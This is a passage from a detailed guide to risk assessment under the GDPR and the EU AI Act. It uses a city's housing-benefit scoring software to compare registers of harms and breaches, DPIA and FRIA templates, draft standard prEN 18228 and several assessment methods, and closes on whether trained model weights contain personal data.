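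Measures that reduce the organisation's loss may not reduce the harm to other people. If the city's software supplier agreed to pay any compensation, the city would lose less money, but the software would refuse just as many eligible families.

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act forbids a register of the organisation's own losses, and managers need one. Kloza and colleagues assign fines and lost reputation to "a separate process", with which the GDPR is not directly concerned. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard meant to support Article 9 of the AI Act, is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It covers damage to property or the environment only where that damage can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

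### Breach of a rule

The EDPS took a different approach in its November 2025 guidance for the EU's own institutions. It describes a risk as having a source, an event, a consequence and a control. It first defines the event as a situation in which the processing impedes people's fundamental rights, then narrows this to non-compliance with an explicit provision of the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which closely resembles the GDPR. It reasons that the regulation exists to protect people's rights, and that compliance is "a proxy to achieve that objective".

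A proxy is useful because it's easier to check than the harm itself. A developer can find out today whether the software stores data it does not need, without waiting eighteen months to see whether a claimant loses a flat. The provisions also give the team a finite list to work through. The EDPS shortens that list to fairness, accuracy, data minimisation, security and certain individual rights, where technical measures can help.

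In this scheme, harm is the consequence of an event. If the city's software uses an outdated income figure, the event may be a breach of the accuracy principle, and the consequence may be that a family loses its benefit. Severity depends on the consequence. A team that copies only the events into its register has a compliance checklist. The EDPS asks for more than that, because it tells controllers to identify the risks to all fundamental rights and warns that its own list is incomplete.

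### Gellert's case for compliance risk and the objections to it

The legal scholar Raphaël Gellert rejects a strict separation between risk and compliance. In *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018), he concludes that the GDPR is about "compliance risk", meaning that the less a controller complies, the worse the consequences for people's rights.

The wording of Article 35 partly supports Gellert's view. A high risk to people's rights and freedoms triggers the DPIA, but the controller must then assess the impact "on the protection of personal data". The view also has a practical advantage, since if risk means poor compliance, a controller cannot excuse a breach by arguing that nobody would suffer much from it.

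According to Kloza and colleagues, a common problem in practice is confusing non-compliance with risks to people's rights. They cite the objection that reducing one to the other goes "against both the wording and the role of the concept in the GDPR". The regulation's wording supports this objection, since it repeatedly refers to risks to the rights and freedoms of natural persons.

The objection based on the role of risk in the GDPR seems stronger. Quelle (2018), in *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation*, says that organisations must calibrate the GDPR's norms to the risks for individuals. Article 24, for example, requires measures that suit the risk. If "risk" meant the chance of non-compliance, the city would have to know the risk to judge whether its measures complied, but that risk would itself depend on whether they complied. The city needs an independent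 estimate of harm to avoid this circularity.

Gellert could reply that the protection of personal data is itself a fundamental right in the EU, so every breach of the GDPR harms somebody's right. That seems too broad for purely administrative duties, as the missing record discussed below shows. Gellert also warns that the definition matters less in the end than the methodology and the type of risk it deals with. This is plausible where breach and harm occur together, as with the outdated income figure, but they do not always occur together.

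### A lawful system that still harms people

Suppose the city's software selects 1,000 of 20,000 claims for a closer check. It works as specified, the city has informed the claimants, and a caseworker decides every claim. In 900 cases the check finds nothing wrong, but those families wait three weeks longer for their money and some fall behind with the rent. Suppose also that no court would find a breach.

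The delay would appear in a register of harms. It would appear in a register of breaches only if somebody argued that it made the processing unfair or disproportionate, and they would have to notice the harm before they could argue that. The finance director would probably have no loss to record, because the families have no grounds to sue.

The EDPB's DPIA template has one section for risks that "exist even if everything works exactly as designed" and another for errors, malfunctions and attacks. This separation is useful because a team that asks only "what could go wrong?" may overlook the risks of a system that works as intended. PANELFIT's *The notion of risk* goes further and identifies the main risk as the controller's excessive power over people, rather than an undesirable event such as an attack.

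The AI Act also provides for this case. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, an authority may find that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then require the company responsible to remove the risk, which may mean changing the product.

### A missing record that harms nobody

Article 30 of the GDPR requires controllers to keep a record of their processing activities. In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland (Boîte electronique judiciaire)* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, an asylum seeker challenged the German migration office's rejection of his application. The office kept an electronic file on him and had sent extracts to a court, but could not produce a complete record or an agreement on joint responsibility for the data.

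The Court ruled that these failures did not in themselves make the processing unlawful, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 May 2023, C-60/22, Bundesrepublik Deutschland (BAMF)*. The man therefore could not demand the erasure of his file on that ground. The reason, according to *Good things come in threes*, a commentary by the law firm HÄRTING, is that such a failure does not automatically mean that the controller has violated the principle of accountability.

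A register of breaches would list the missing record. A register of harms would include it, if at all, only as a cause of other problems, such as staff overlooking a copy of a file because nobody wrote down where it was. A company's finance director would add a possible fine, with the same upper limit as for a neglected DPIA. For the migration office, that entry would be close to zero because German law bars administrative fines against public bodies.

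Under the EDPS's scheme, the missing record would get the lowest severity because it has almost no consequence. The team might then "accept" it, as the school accepted the forgotten lunches. But a controller can't choose to go without a record that the law requires, however harmless the gap, so the team needs to check whether such duties are met instead of rating them.

The AI Act treats missing paperwork the same way. If a high-risk system's technical documentation is unavailable, the authority must order the provider to correct this. The European Commission's *Article 83* page shows no requirement to find a risk first. If the provider does not comply, the authority must restrict the system or take it off the market.

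### Harm to people whose data were never used

A city installs an AI system to control its traffic lights. Sensors under the road count cars, and the system shortens the green phase for pedestrians when traffic is heavy. People with walking frames are still on the crossing when the cars start to move.

The sensors collect no personal data, so the GDPR does not apply to them and a list of possible GDPR breaches would be empty. But if the system is a safety component of road traffic management, the AI Act classes it as high-risk, and Article 9 requires its provider to address the danger to pedestrians. The finance director would probably list that danger too, since the city may be liable for an accident.

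A DPIA can have the same gap, as with the claimant's partner, because the EDPB's template also refers to the rights of "data subjects". A register for both laws should therefore have a column for "people affected", whether or not the system holds their data.

### A small harm spread over millions

Suppose a supermarket sends, without a legal basis, the purchase histories of 5 million customers to the company that trains its discount model. Most customers suffer only a slight loss of control over their data.

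This is one entry in a register of breaches, just as it would be if the supermarket had sent the histories of 50 customers. A register of harms can also understate it if the team thinks about one typical customer and picks the lowest severity. The AI Act's definition of risk does not specify whether severity means the harm to each person or the total. Scale does matter in the Act's definition of a "widespread infringement", which covers harm to "the collective interests of individuals" in several member states. The EDPB treats a very large number of people as a factor that can raise a risk rating.

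Here the finance director may be more realistic than the team. Datenschutz Bayern (2025), the Bavarian data protection authority, reports that in February 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated loss of control over data as damage, in a case about unauthorised staff who managed civil servants' personnel files. If a court awarded each of the supermarket's customers €50, the total would be €250 million. But the figure depends on how many sue, and people rarely go to court over €50. The harm remains even if nobody sues, so the register should state how many people each risk affects.

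### A register that satisfies both laws

Under either law, an organisation needs to record both harms and breaches of the rules. A DPIA covers compliance as well as risks to people, according to recital 90 of the GDPR, which PANELFIT quotes, and *WP29 Criteria for a DPIA*, a checklist from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor.

The risk analysis in Article 9 of the AI Act is about harm, but the provider must also test whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights. A provider that tracks only injuries could miss such an incident.

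The simplest arrangement is a register of harms, which the team rates, and a list of legal duties, which it marks as met or not met. Cross-references connect the two. The city's entries might look like this:

| Finding | People affected | Legal duty | What the city can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated income figures lead to wrong refusals | Claimants and their households | Accuracy (GDPR Article 5) | Must take every reasonable step to correct the figures; then rates the remaining harm |
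| Closer checks delay payment by three weeks | Claimants, their households and landlords | None breached | Rates the harm, then reduces it, accepts it or stops the checks |
| The record of processing is incomplete | Nobody directly | Record-keeping (GDPR Article 30) | Must complete the record; no rating |

Deciding whether the benefit of the checks can justify the delay is part of judging acceptability. Any compensation the city may have to pay belongs in the finance director's own register, where it cannot affect the rating of a harm.

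The team can use each list to check the other. For every duty, it asks who would suffer if the city failed to meet it, which may reveal a harm nobody had thought of. It also checks whether a rule already prohibits each harm. If so, the city has to comply with that rule even if the team rates the harm as low.

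## Choosing a method: templates, guidance and standards

The city now knows it needs a register of harms and a list of legal duties, but not how to fill them in. Data protection authorities, standards bodies and governments have published many documents that could help, but they serve quite different purposes.

A template is a form that shows an organisation what to write down, while a method explains how to work out the answers. If the form has a box for likelihood, the method explains what "high" means and what evidence would support it. A standard is a document that the members of a standards body have agreed on. If it contains requirements, an organisation can conform to it, and an auditor can check whether it does. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requested to support an EU law. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal,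 the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

A document's title often doesn't show which of these it is. ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005, both international AI standards, contain only recommendations, so an auditor has no requirements to check. A European standard that contains requirements may still lack harmonised status. In June 2026, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the quality management standard, listed the vote as closed but the standard as "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act. A company that followed the standard at that point might have had a good procedure, but the law would not have presumed that it complied with the Act.

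### The EDPB's DPIA template

The EDPB's template has seven sections, numbered 0 to 6, and comes with an explainer. Filling it in for the housing software shows what each section is for.

Section 0 identifies the controller, its processors and the planned dates. It also records who carried out the DPIA, why, and what they left out. The city could note here that it has not assessed the model's training, because the supplier did the training on its own responsibility. A responsible official, such as the managing director of a company, has to approve the finished document.

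In Section 1, the controller describes the data, the purposes of the processing and how the data moves from collection to deletion. The controller also lists the assets that support the processing. The EDPB's examples of assets include models, staff and contracts as well as servers. Controllers can group assets and leave out small items that are easy to replace, so the city doesn't have to list every caseworker's laptop.

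Section 2 covers the legal basis for each purpose, the retention periods and the quality of the data. It then lists the measures that support compliance in tables, where the controller marks each one as planned, partially implemented or implemented. The EDPB reserves "implemented" for measures that operate in the live environment, with evidence that they work. For example, if the staff handbook tells caseworkers to review every low score, the city can't mark that measure as implemented until it has checked that they do.

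Section 3 covers necessity, proportionality and the threats that exist even when the processing works as designed. The controller needs evidence that the processing achieves its purpose and that no less intrusive alternative would achieve it. The template has no separate box for a model's error rates, so the city could enter them here, as evidence of whether the software works, or under data quality in Section 2, since a claimant's score is also personal data.

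Section 4 contains the risk analysis itself. The controller adds threats from errors, malfunctions and attacks, and must consider at least illegitimate access to the data, unwanted changes and loss. It explains its method, then puts these threats and the ones from Section 3 into a single table with their likelihood, severity and risk level. The first rating, which the EDPB calls "inherent risk", takes into account the measures planned from the start. If a risk is too high, the controller adds measures, rates the risk again and sets out who will carry them out and by when. The table also has a column for "modulating factors", which are circumstances that raise or lower a risk without causing it, such as the number of people concerned.

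Section 5 records the data protection officer's advice and what the controller did about it. It also records the views of the people affected, or the reasons for not obtaining them. In Section 6 the controller chooses one of four outcomes: abandon the processing, consult the authority, go ahead, or go ahead only once certain conditions are met.

Every rating in this document depends on the method described in the short box in Section 4. A controller can link there to the source of an established method but has to explain a scale of its own in full. An annex to the explainer lists 31 authorities and links to guidance from 17 of them, so the same risk may get a different rating depending on whose method the controller picks.

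The consultation on the template closed on 9 June 2026, and the EDPB appears not to have published a final version by early December. It plans to finalise the text before the national authorities adopt it or align their own forms with it. Until then, it encourages organisations to use version 1.0. The law firm Matheson advises controllers to compare their own forms with the template now, because the pending reform of the GDPR may make it mandatory. That seems sensible for the city, which might otherwise have to move a long document into a new structure later.

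### The Commission's questionnaire and the Catalan template

The European Commission's draft FRIA template is a questionnaire that follows the six items in Article 27(1) of the AI Act. The AI Office drew it up with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need a FRIA, when they have to carry it out, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems.

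Deployers will be able to fill in the final version through an online tool. Under the amended Article 27(5), reproduced on the page *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the final version must also leave room for material from the DPIA where relevant. Article 27(1) contains no rating scale, so a deployer that wants to compare a wrongly refused claim with a three-week delay may need a method from elsewhere.

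The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, offers such a method. It presented its FRIA model to the Parliament of Catalonia in January 2025, after trying it on four real cases (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). APDCAT's *Congres CIDAI 2025* reports that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country already use the model as a reference, and describes work on a version that combines the FRIA with a DPIA.

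That combined version, the 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, starts with a shared description of the project. Early questions include whether the AI could affect the rights of third parties as well as the people concerned, and whether synthetic data would achieve the same result. The organisation then checks whether it needs a DPIA, a FRIA or both. The DPIA part covers necessity and proportionality, people's rights over their data, and data security.

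The FRIA part builds each rating from two factors. Likelihood combines the probability of the harm with exposure, meaning how many of the people concerned it could reach. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it. This helps with the housing software because it can separate harms that may start with the same low score, such as a three-week delay and a lost home. A family can catch up on late rent far more easily than it can get its flat back.

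However, the combined template rates security risks by impact and probability in the DPIA part, but risks to fundamental rights by the four indicators in the FRIA part. A leak of claimants' bank records could therefore appear in both parts with different ratings. The city would need to decide which rating counts and refer to it in the other part.

In October 2026 APDCAT also released free software for its FRIA model. The user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect, gives each right four ratings and adds measures to reduce the risk. The program then recalculates the remaining risk. It runs entirely on the user's computer. Rijo reports APDCAT's warning that "The results depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization". The program applies the method consistently, but it can't correct the result if a city underestimates how many claimants get a wrong score.

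The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero led the group behind the Catalan model and prepared an advice note for researchers with EU funding. Mantelero (2026) states in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* that the note is not official EU guidance. According to Rijo (2026) in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the note rates likelihood and severity for each right on four levels, without numeric scores or averages across rights. Averaging would make the housing software look harmless if it had little effect on five rights but a devastating effect on a family's access to housing support.

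### The draft standard prEN 18228

The draft European standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, describes a method for providers of any size to manage the risks of their AI systems. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI wrote it to support the AI Act, and it covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights over a system's whole life. According to CEN-CENELEC, it builds on risk management for product safety, and several of its definitions come from standards for medical devices. The housing software's supplier could follow it, but the city could not use it as a ready-made FRIA.

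After the scope and definitions, the clauses follow the order in which a provider would work:

- Clause 4 covers preparation: management's responsibilities, competent staff, criteria for acceptable risk, a plan and a file for the records.
- Clause 5 links the process to the system's life cycle.
- Clause 6 covers risk analysis. The provider starts from the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, and estimates the risks.
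- In clause 7, the provider evaluates those risks.
- Clause 8 covers testing, including tests under real-world conditions.
- Clause 9 covers risk control, with a ranking of measures and a check of the risk that remains.
- Clause 10 deals with the overall residual risk.
- Clauses 11 and 12 cover a review of the process and the collection of information before and after the system reaches the market.

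The order matters because the provider sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it knows the ratings. The draft requires these criteria but does not specify acceptable levels, so two providers could both conform to it and tolerate different error rates.

The draft also separates a hazard from the harm it may cause, with a "risk scenario" and a "hazardous situation" in between. For the housing software, the hazard might be that the model scores irregular incomes unreliably. In the scenario, a waiter with changing shifts applies for benefit and gets a low score. The situation becomes hazardous when a caseworker relies on that score, and the harm occurs when the waiter loses the benefit. A provider that spells out these steps can see several places where it could intervene, such as by improving the model, having the software flag irregular incomes, or hiding the score until the caseworker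 has read the file.

Annex A gives examples of hazards and harms. Annex C covers fundamental rights, which fills a gap because product-safety methods were developed with injuries in mind. A burn from a faulty heater is fairly easy to recognise. Discrimination by a scoring rule is harder to recognise because it may depend on the rule's justification as well as its effect, and the level of protection can vary between countries.

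In May 2026, CEN submitted the draft for enquiry, a round of comments and voting by its members, the national standards bodies. The comment period in Finland ran from 10 May to 9 July, according to the national standards body SFS (2026). The German draft of the CEN-CENELEC text was open for comment from 11 September to 11 November. The document still appears to be a draft in early December, so nobody can yet claim conformity with a finished standard.

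CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure under which a standard is published after a positive enquiry, without a formal vote. The committee would address the comments in the next version. If prEN 18228 is published this way, providers will get a standard sooner, but the first edition may contain flaws that commenters have already pointed out. A provider that bases its own procedure on that edition should expect to revise that procedure later.

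### Why conformity would matter more than following guidance

Suppose the housing software's supplier follows a voluntary framework and an authority questions its risk management. The supplier can use its records as evidence, but it has to show how they satisfy each paragraph of Article 9. If the supplier conforms to a harmonised standard instead, the authority has to start by presuming that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The supplier then has much less to prove, and customers such as the city can require conformity with the standard in their contracts.

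The finished standard would create a presumption of conformity only once its reference appeared in the Official Journal. The presumption would extend only to the legal requirements the standard covers, which an annex to the draft is meant to set out. An authority could rebut the presumption, and could still act against a compliant system that presents a risk. The supplier can also use another method if it can show that the method satisfies the law.

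The standard may also influence the rules for AI inside products. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council want the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product law. These are to build on the harmonised standards for each, so a choice made in the AI risk management standard could end up in standards for medical devices or lifts.

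The GDPR has no comparable presumption for DPIA methods. Its closest equivalent is an approved code of conduct, which Article 35(8) requires controllers to take into account in a DPIA. Section 1 of the EDPB's template has a field for such codes. A controller that uses a national authority's method will probably have less to explain to that authority, but using the method does not make the DPIA's conclusions correct.

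### Six methods compared

Methods for assessing privacy risks are older than the GDPR. In 2011, EU data protection authorities endorsed one for radio-frequency tags, the small chips in travel passes and shop labels (Rijo, 2026, *DPIA*). Today's methods differ mainly in what they examine. A wrong housing benefit score is a good test of them because it can harm a family even when nobody has attacked the system.

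Under the method of the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, an organisation rates the risk that someone gains illegitimate access to data, changes them or makes them disappear. A wrong score does not fit easily into any of these categories, since the data may be correct and secure. The city would treat it as a question of accuracy in a separate part on legal principles, where it would not have to estimate a likelihood.

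The Spanish authority, the AEPD, published a broader guide in 2021. It lists many risk factors, such as scoring people or using data about vulnerable groups, with suggested risk levels. The city would quickly see that its project is risky, but it would still have to identify what might happen to a claimant, because a factor such as "scoring" is not an event.

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts the general process of ISO 31000 to AI. It suits an organisation that wants to manage AI risks in the same process as its other risks, but, like ISO 31000, it focuses on the organisation's own objectives. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) starts from the effects of an AI system on individuals, groups and society, so the assessment would centre on how the wrong score affects people.

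The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), arranges the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It would encourage the city to measure how often scores are wrong and to make someone responsible for acting on the result. It doesn't define how much error is acceptable.

HUDERIA (2024) comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Besides the probability of a harm, it considers the harm's scale, scope and reversibility. It also gives the people affected a larger role than most methods do. Claimants could tell the city things its staff might not know, such as how quickly local landlords evict tenants who fall behind on rent.

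| Method | Purpose | Unit of analysis | Scales | Output | Gaps for a DPIA or FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNIL method | Carrying out a DPIA | A processing operation and its supporting assets | Four levels each for severity and likelihood | A DPIA with an action plan and formal approval | Rated risks centre on data security; harm from a system that works as designed is harder to place |
| AEPD guide | Managing data protection risk in any processing, including a DPIA | A processing activity in its context | Four levels each for impact and probability; lists of risk factors | Risk levels before and after measures; DPIA records | Not specific to machine learning; written for the GDPR, so people outside the data need adding |
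| ISO/IEC 23894 | Adapting general risk management to AI | An organisation's AI activities | None fixed | A risk management process and its records | Starts from the organisation's objectives; no GDPR test of necessity |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assessing an AI system's effects on people and society | An AI system and its foreseeable uses | None fixed | A documented impact assessment | No GDPR test of necessity; the organisation must supply thresholds |
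| NIST framework | Managing AI risks to people, organisations and the environment | An AI system and the organisation around it | None fixed | Results under four functions, which an organisation can adapt to its own use | Not designed for EU legal duties; no limit on acceptable risk |
| HUDERIA | Assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | An AI system in its social context | Scale, scope, reversibility and probability | An impact assessment and a mitigation plan | Does not follow the contents of Article 35 or Article 27; needs time and expertise in rights |

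No row in the table covers everything, so most organisations that must carry out both a DPIA and a FRIA will have to combine documents. Taking the structure from a legal template and adding one method is usually easier than merging several methods. If the city used the French scale for security risks, the Spanish one for other data protection risks and HUDERIA for rights, it would have three kinds of "high" risk and no way to rank them against each other.

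### A procedure for choosing

An organisation should start from its own legal duties. The city needs a DPIA and, once the AI Act's rules apply, a FRIA, so it can begin with the EDPB's template and the final version of the Commission's questionnaire. Its supplier must run a risk management process under Article 9 and would do better to follow the sequence of prEN 18228. The florist with a delivery list needs neither a DPIA nor a FRIA, and a short note on how it keeps the list safe may be enough.

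If the city starts from the method its IT department already uses, it may fail to consider whether it needs all the data it uses. With the NIST framework, for example, it might produce excellent records of its tests but never ask whether it needed ten years of bank records.

The organisation then has to decide whose harm counts, because this rules out some methods or at least shows where to adapt them. It can test a method by checking how it handles one known harm. For example, the city could use the case of a claimant's partner who loses their home, and about whom the software holds no data. If the method doesn't cover the partner, the city needs to widen it before the analysis begins. If the harm appears only as a "possible compensation claim", the method is assessing the city's losses rather than the partner's.

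The team should check a candidate method against the mandatory contents in Article 35(7) of the GDPR or Article 27(1) of the AI Act, looking at what the method produces as well as its headings. A heading called "impact" does not help much if the method gives no way to tell a serious impact from a minor one. A method without scales can still be suitable, but the city then has to write its own and explain them in Section 4 of the EDPB's template.

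Finally, the team needs a technique for finding threats, such as a catalogue of known attacks or a step-by-step review of the system. Templates leave the threats column blank, so a team can complete one and still miss the most important threat. A general privacy method may lead the city to consider a stolen laptop but not a model that reproduces parts of its training data.

The city might therefore choose the EDPB's template for its records, the four Catalan indicators for its ratings and a catalogue of machine learning threats to find the risks. A city with time to interview claimants could reasonably choose HUDERIA instead. Either city should try its method on two or three risks before adopting it. If two colleagues independently rate the same wrong score and one chooses "low" while the other chooses "very high", the descriptions of the levels need revising.

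### When one analysis can serve both laws

One analysis can serve as the basis for a DPIA and a FRIA if the same organisation owes both, for the same system and the same use. The city meets these conditions. It can keep one register and use it to complete both forms, but its DPIA would not cover the FRIA's six items completely. If it uses the EDPB's template, it would have to make additions like these:

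| FRIA item | What the DPIA may already contain | What the city should add |
|---|---|---|
| Processes that use the system | The description of the processing in Section 1 | What caseworkers do with a score, if the description stops at the data |
| Period and frequency of use | Planned dates in Section 0; duration and frequency for each claimant in Section 1 | How often the city runs the software overall |
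| People and groups affected | Categories of claimants in Section 1 | Partners, children and others whose data the software does not use |
| Specific risks of harm | The threats and ratings in Sections 3 and 4 | Harm to these other people, and the provider's information about the system's limits |
| Human oversight | Safeguards on automated decisions in Section 2 | Who may overrule a score, and how this follows the provider's instructions |
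| Measures if a risk materialises | Parts of the action plan in Section 4 | Complaint procedures and internal responsibilities |

The city should also keep the DPIA's test of necessity and proportionality, although Article 27 does not require it. A document that covered only the requirements common to both laws would satisfy neither.

The supplier's analysis can't replace the city's, because it covers the software in general. The city can reuse the supplier's test results, but it should check whether the people in those tests resemble its claimants. If the supplier trained the model on personal data as a controller, it may also need its own DPIA for the training.

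A city that builds the software itself is the provider, deployer and controller, so it could run a single risk management process for all three duties, though the deadlines would still differ. If training the model on old claims is likely to pose a high risk, the city must finish a DPIA before the training starts. The FRIA is due before the first use, perhaps a year later, when the city knows far more about how often the model is wrong. It should update the DPIA's analysis with what it has learned instead of copying the old ratings into the FRIA.

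The city would need neither a DPIA nor a FRIA for its AI traffic lights, because the sensors collect no personal data and the FRIA exemption for critical infrastructure includes road traffic management. The main risk analysis would then be the provider's under Article 9.

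## Assets, risk sources and threats in a machine learning system

The city has chosen its form and scales, but the threats column in its register is still empty. To fill it, the team has to know what the system consists of, what could cause harm and who could be harmed. From here on, suppose the housing software also includes an assistant built on a large language model, a model trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. Caseworkers ask the assistant questions about a claim, and it answers using passages it retrieves from the city's files.

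### How a cause leads to harm

The EDPB template uses four words for the parts of a risk:

- An **asset** is any resource, tangible or intangible, that the organisation uses to process personal data. For the AI Act, the team should add whatever else the system needs to run, since a road sensor that records no personal data can still fail.
- A **risk source** is the underlying cause from which a threat can arise, such as a software bug or a long retention period.
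- A **threat** is a circumstance or event that could harm people's rights and freedoms.
- The **impact** is what happens to people if the threat materialises.

A team can test an entry by writing it as one sentence. For example, because the training data contain few claims from people with irregular incomes (risk source), the scoring model (asset) may give a waiter's claim too low a score (threat), and the waiter's household may lose its housing benefit (impact). An entry such as "hackers" fails because it contains no event or victim.

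One source can lead to several threats. If the city keeps bank records for ten years, a thief could read them, and a caseworker could hold a nine-year-old debt against a claimant. Several sources can also lead to the same threat. For example, a low score may result from a typing error, a mislabelled old claim or sabotage. The register is easier to use if each threat has its own row listing all its sources. The team should split a row when the people affected or the consequences differ widely.

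Official documents disagree about whether attacks are risk sources or threats. The EDPB counts phishing and ransomware as risk sources, and its examples of threats are linking, identifying, inaccuracy and data disclosure. CEN's *prEN 18282*, a draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, calls the manipulation of training data a threat. In the EDPB's terms, the manipulation is the risk source and the resulting wrong score is the threat. The EDPB's approach suits a register of harms to people, because a person who loses a benefit over a wrong score is harmed equally whether sabotage or a typing error caused it.

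"Vulnerability" also has two meanings. In cybersecurity, it is an exploitable weakness in the system. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses the word for circumstances that make those exposed to a hazard susceptible to harm. A family without savings is vulnerable in this second sense even if the software has no weakness. The team should record this second kind of vulnerability alongside the people affected, to inform the later rating.

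### The same chain in prEN 18228

The housing software's supplier will probably use the vocabulary of product safety, so the city needs to translate. The waiter's case has already illustrated the terms of CEN-CENELEC's draft risk management standard, which defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". They correspond roughly to the EDPB's words as follows:

| EDPB template | prEN 18228 | Example |
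|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Hazard, or the cause of a hazard | The model scores irregular incomes unreliably because it learned from too few of them |
| Threat | Risk scenario | A waiter applies and gets too low a score |
| No separate word | Hazardous situation | A caseworker relies on the score |
| Impact | Harm | The waiter loses the benefit |

The two sets of terms do not match for intrusions into privacy. When the clerk in the earlier example reads a neighbour's file, the disclosure is a threat in the EDPB's terms, and the team still has to assess its consequences. CEN-CENELEC already counts the same act as harm, because interference with a fundamental right is harm even if it causes no further detriment and the neighbour never learns of it. A city that copies "disclosure" from the supplier's harm column into its own impact column may never consider whether the disclosure could reveal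 someone's address to a violent former partner.

The drafts also differ on whether a threat can be a hazard. CEN-CENELEC notes that cyber threats can be hazards or cause them. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the companion draft on logging, repeats the definition of hazard but adds that threats to the system count as hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), which proposes a formal vocabulary for AI risks, treats threats and hazards as two types of risk source. No set of definitions is legally binding at present, so the city can keep the EDPB's terms, define them once at the top of the register and translate any material it takes from the supplier into those terms.

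### Drawing the boundary and listing the assets

The system boundary determines what the team examines. A useful way to draw it is to follow the data from their origin to the point where the result affects a person, and to include every part that could change the outcome. For the housing software, this path runs from old claims and bank records through training and scoring to the caseworker's decision and the appeal. Drawing the boundary around the scoring model alone would leave out a caseworker who treats a score as a final decision, and drawing it around the whole housing department would bring in things that don't affect the outcome.

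The city may leave the model's training to the supplier, as long as it says so in the DPIA, but if poor training data lead to wrong scores, the city's claimants will receive them. The training data therefore belong on the city's list of possible risk sources, even though the supplier has to examine them.

The city's list of assets might look like this:

| Asset group | What it contains | Why it matters to people |
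|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Old claims and bank records | Gaps can cause wrong scores, and a leak would expose past claimants |
| Labels | The recorded answer for each old claim, such as "fraud" | They may show whom the city investigated rather than who committed fraud |
| Model weights | The learned parameters of the scoring model and the language model | A change can alter every score, and the weights may reveal training data |
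| Retrieval store | Copies of letters and files that the assistant can search | An outdated copy may survive after staff correct the original |
| Prompts and logs | The assistant's standing instructions, caseworkers' questions and the answers | A question may mention an illness that appears nowhere in the claim |
| Interfaces | The caseworkers' screen, the claimants' portal and links to other software | A badly designed screen can make a guess look like a fact |
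| Suppliers | The software company, the cloud host and the developer of the language model | A supplier may keep data or update a model without telling the city |
| Staff and procedures | Caseworkers, administrators, score thresholds and appeals | A strict threshold sends more families to the closer check |

The EDPB wants controllers to list an asset if its compromise would plausibly affect people's rights non-trivially. Examples are databases, access controls and public-facing portals. Controllers should then use the same asset groups in the risk analysis and keep any inventory of individual devices in separate technical documentation.

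To find the right level of detail, the team can split a group of assets whenever its members face different threats or affect different people. The scoring model and the language model need separate lines because one may score a claim wrongly, while the other may reproduce text from a stranger's letter. The team should also ask what each asset does when it works, not only what happens if it is compromised, because a score threshold can harm families without anybody tampering with it.

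### Whether a trained model contains personal data

The legal treatment of the model weights depends on whether they contain personal data. If they do, the GDPR applies to storing and sharing them, a stolen copy may be a personal data breach, and people can request access or erasure. Otherwise, the city can treat the weights like any other software.

Data protection authorities have given different answers on whether a trained model contains personal data. In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's authority argued that a large language model stores no personal data, because training turns text into fragments and mathematical relationships between them. In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, which the Irish authority had requested, the EDPB instead concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case.

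Under the EDPB's opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training data from the model and that queries could produce such data, whether or not the user intended this. The assessment must consider all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data can't be anonymous. The EDPB's example is a model trained on one person's recordings to imitate that person's voice.

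How much a model can reveal about the people in its training data depends heavily on the type of model. Suppose the supplier offers a scoring formula with 12 weights that it trained on 50,000 claims. An outsider could hardly learn anything about one claimant from those 12 numbers. Another product compares each new claim with the most similar old ones. It has to keep the old claims as part of the model, so the model contains personal data if anyone can identify the claimants. The assistant's language model, further trained on the city's letters, is harder to assess. It stores no readable letters, but it might reproduce a sentence about somebody's illness, and only tests can indicate how likely that is.

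Under the opinion, authorities should look at how the developer selected and reduced the training data, how well the model resisted attempts to extract that data, and who can use the model. A model that a few employees use may need less testing than one open to the public. However, the opinion gives no figure for "insignificant", and a better test might extract data even if an earlier one extracted none.

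The EDPS explains why inspecting a model's weights does not show whether the model contains personal data. If Jane Doe asks an organisation to delete her data from a deep neural network, nobody can identify the parameters that represent her, and those parameters may also represent other people. If the right question makes the model print her address, it makes little difference to her that nobody can find the address in the weights, although a defender of the Hamburg view could take the failure to find it as evidence that the model contains no data about her.

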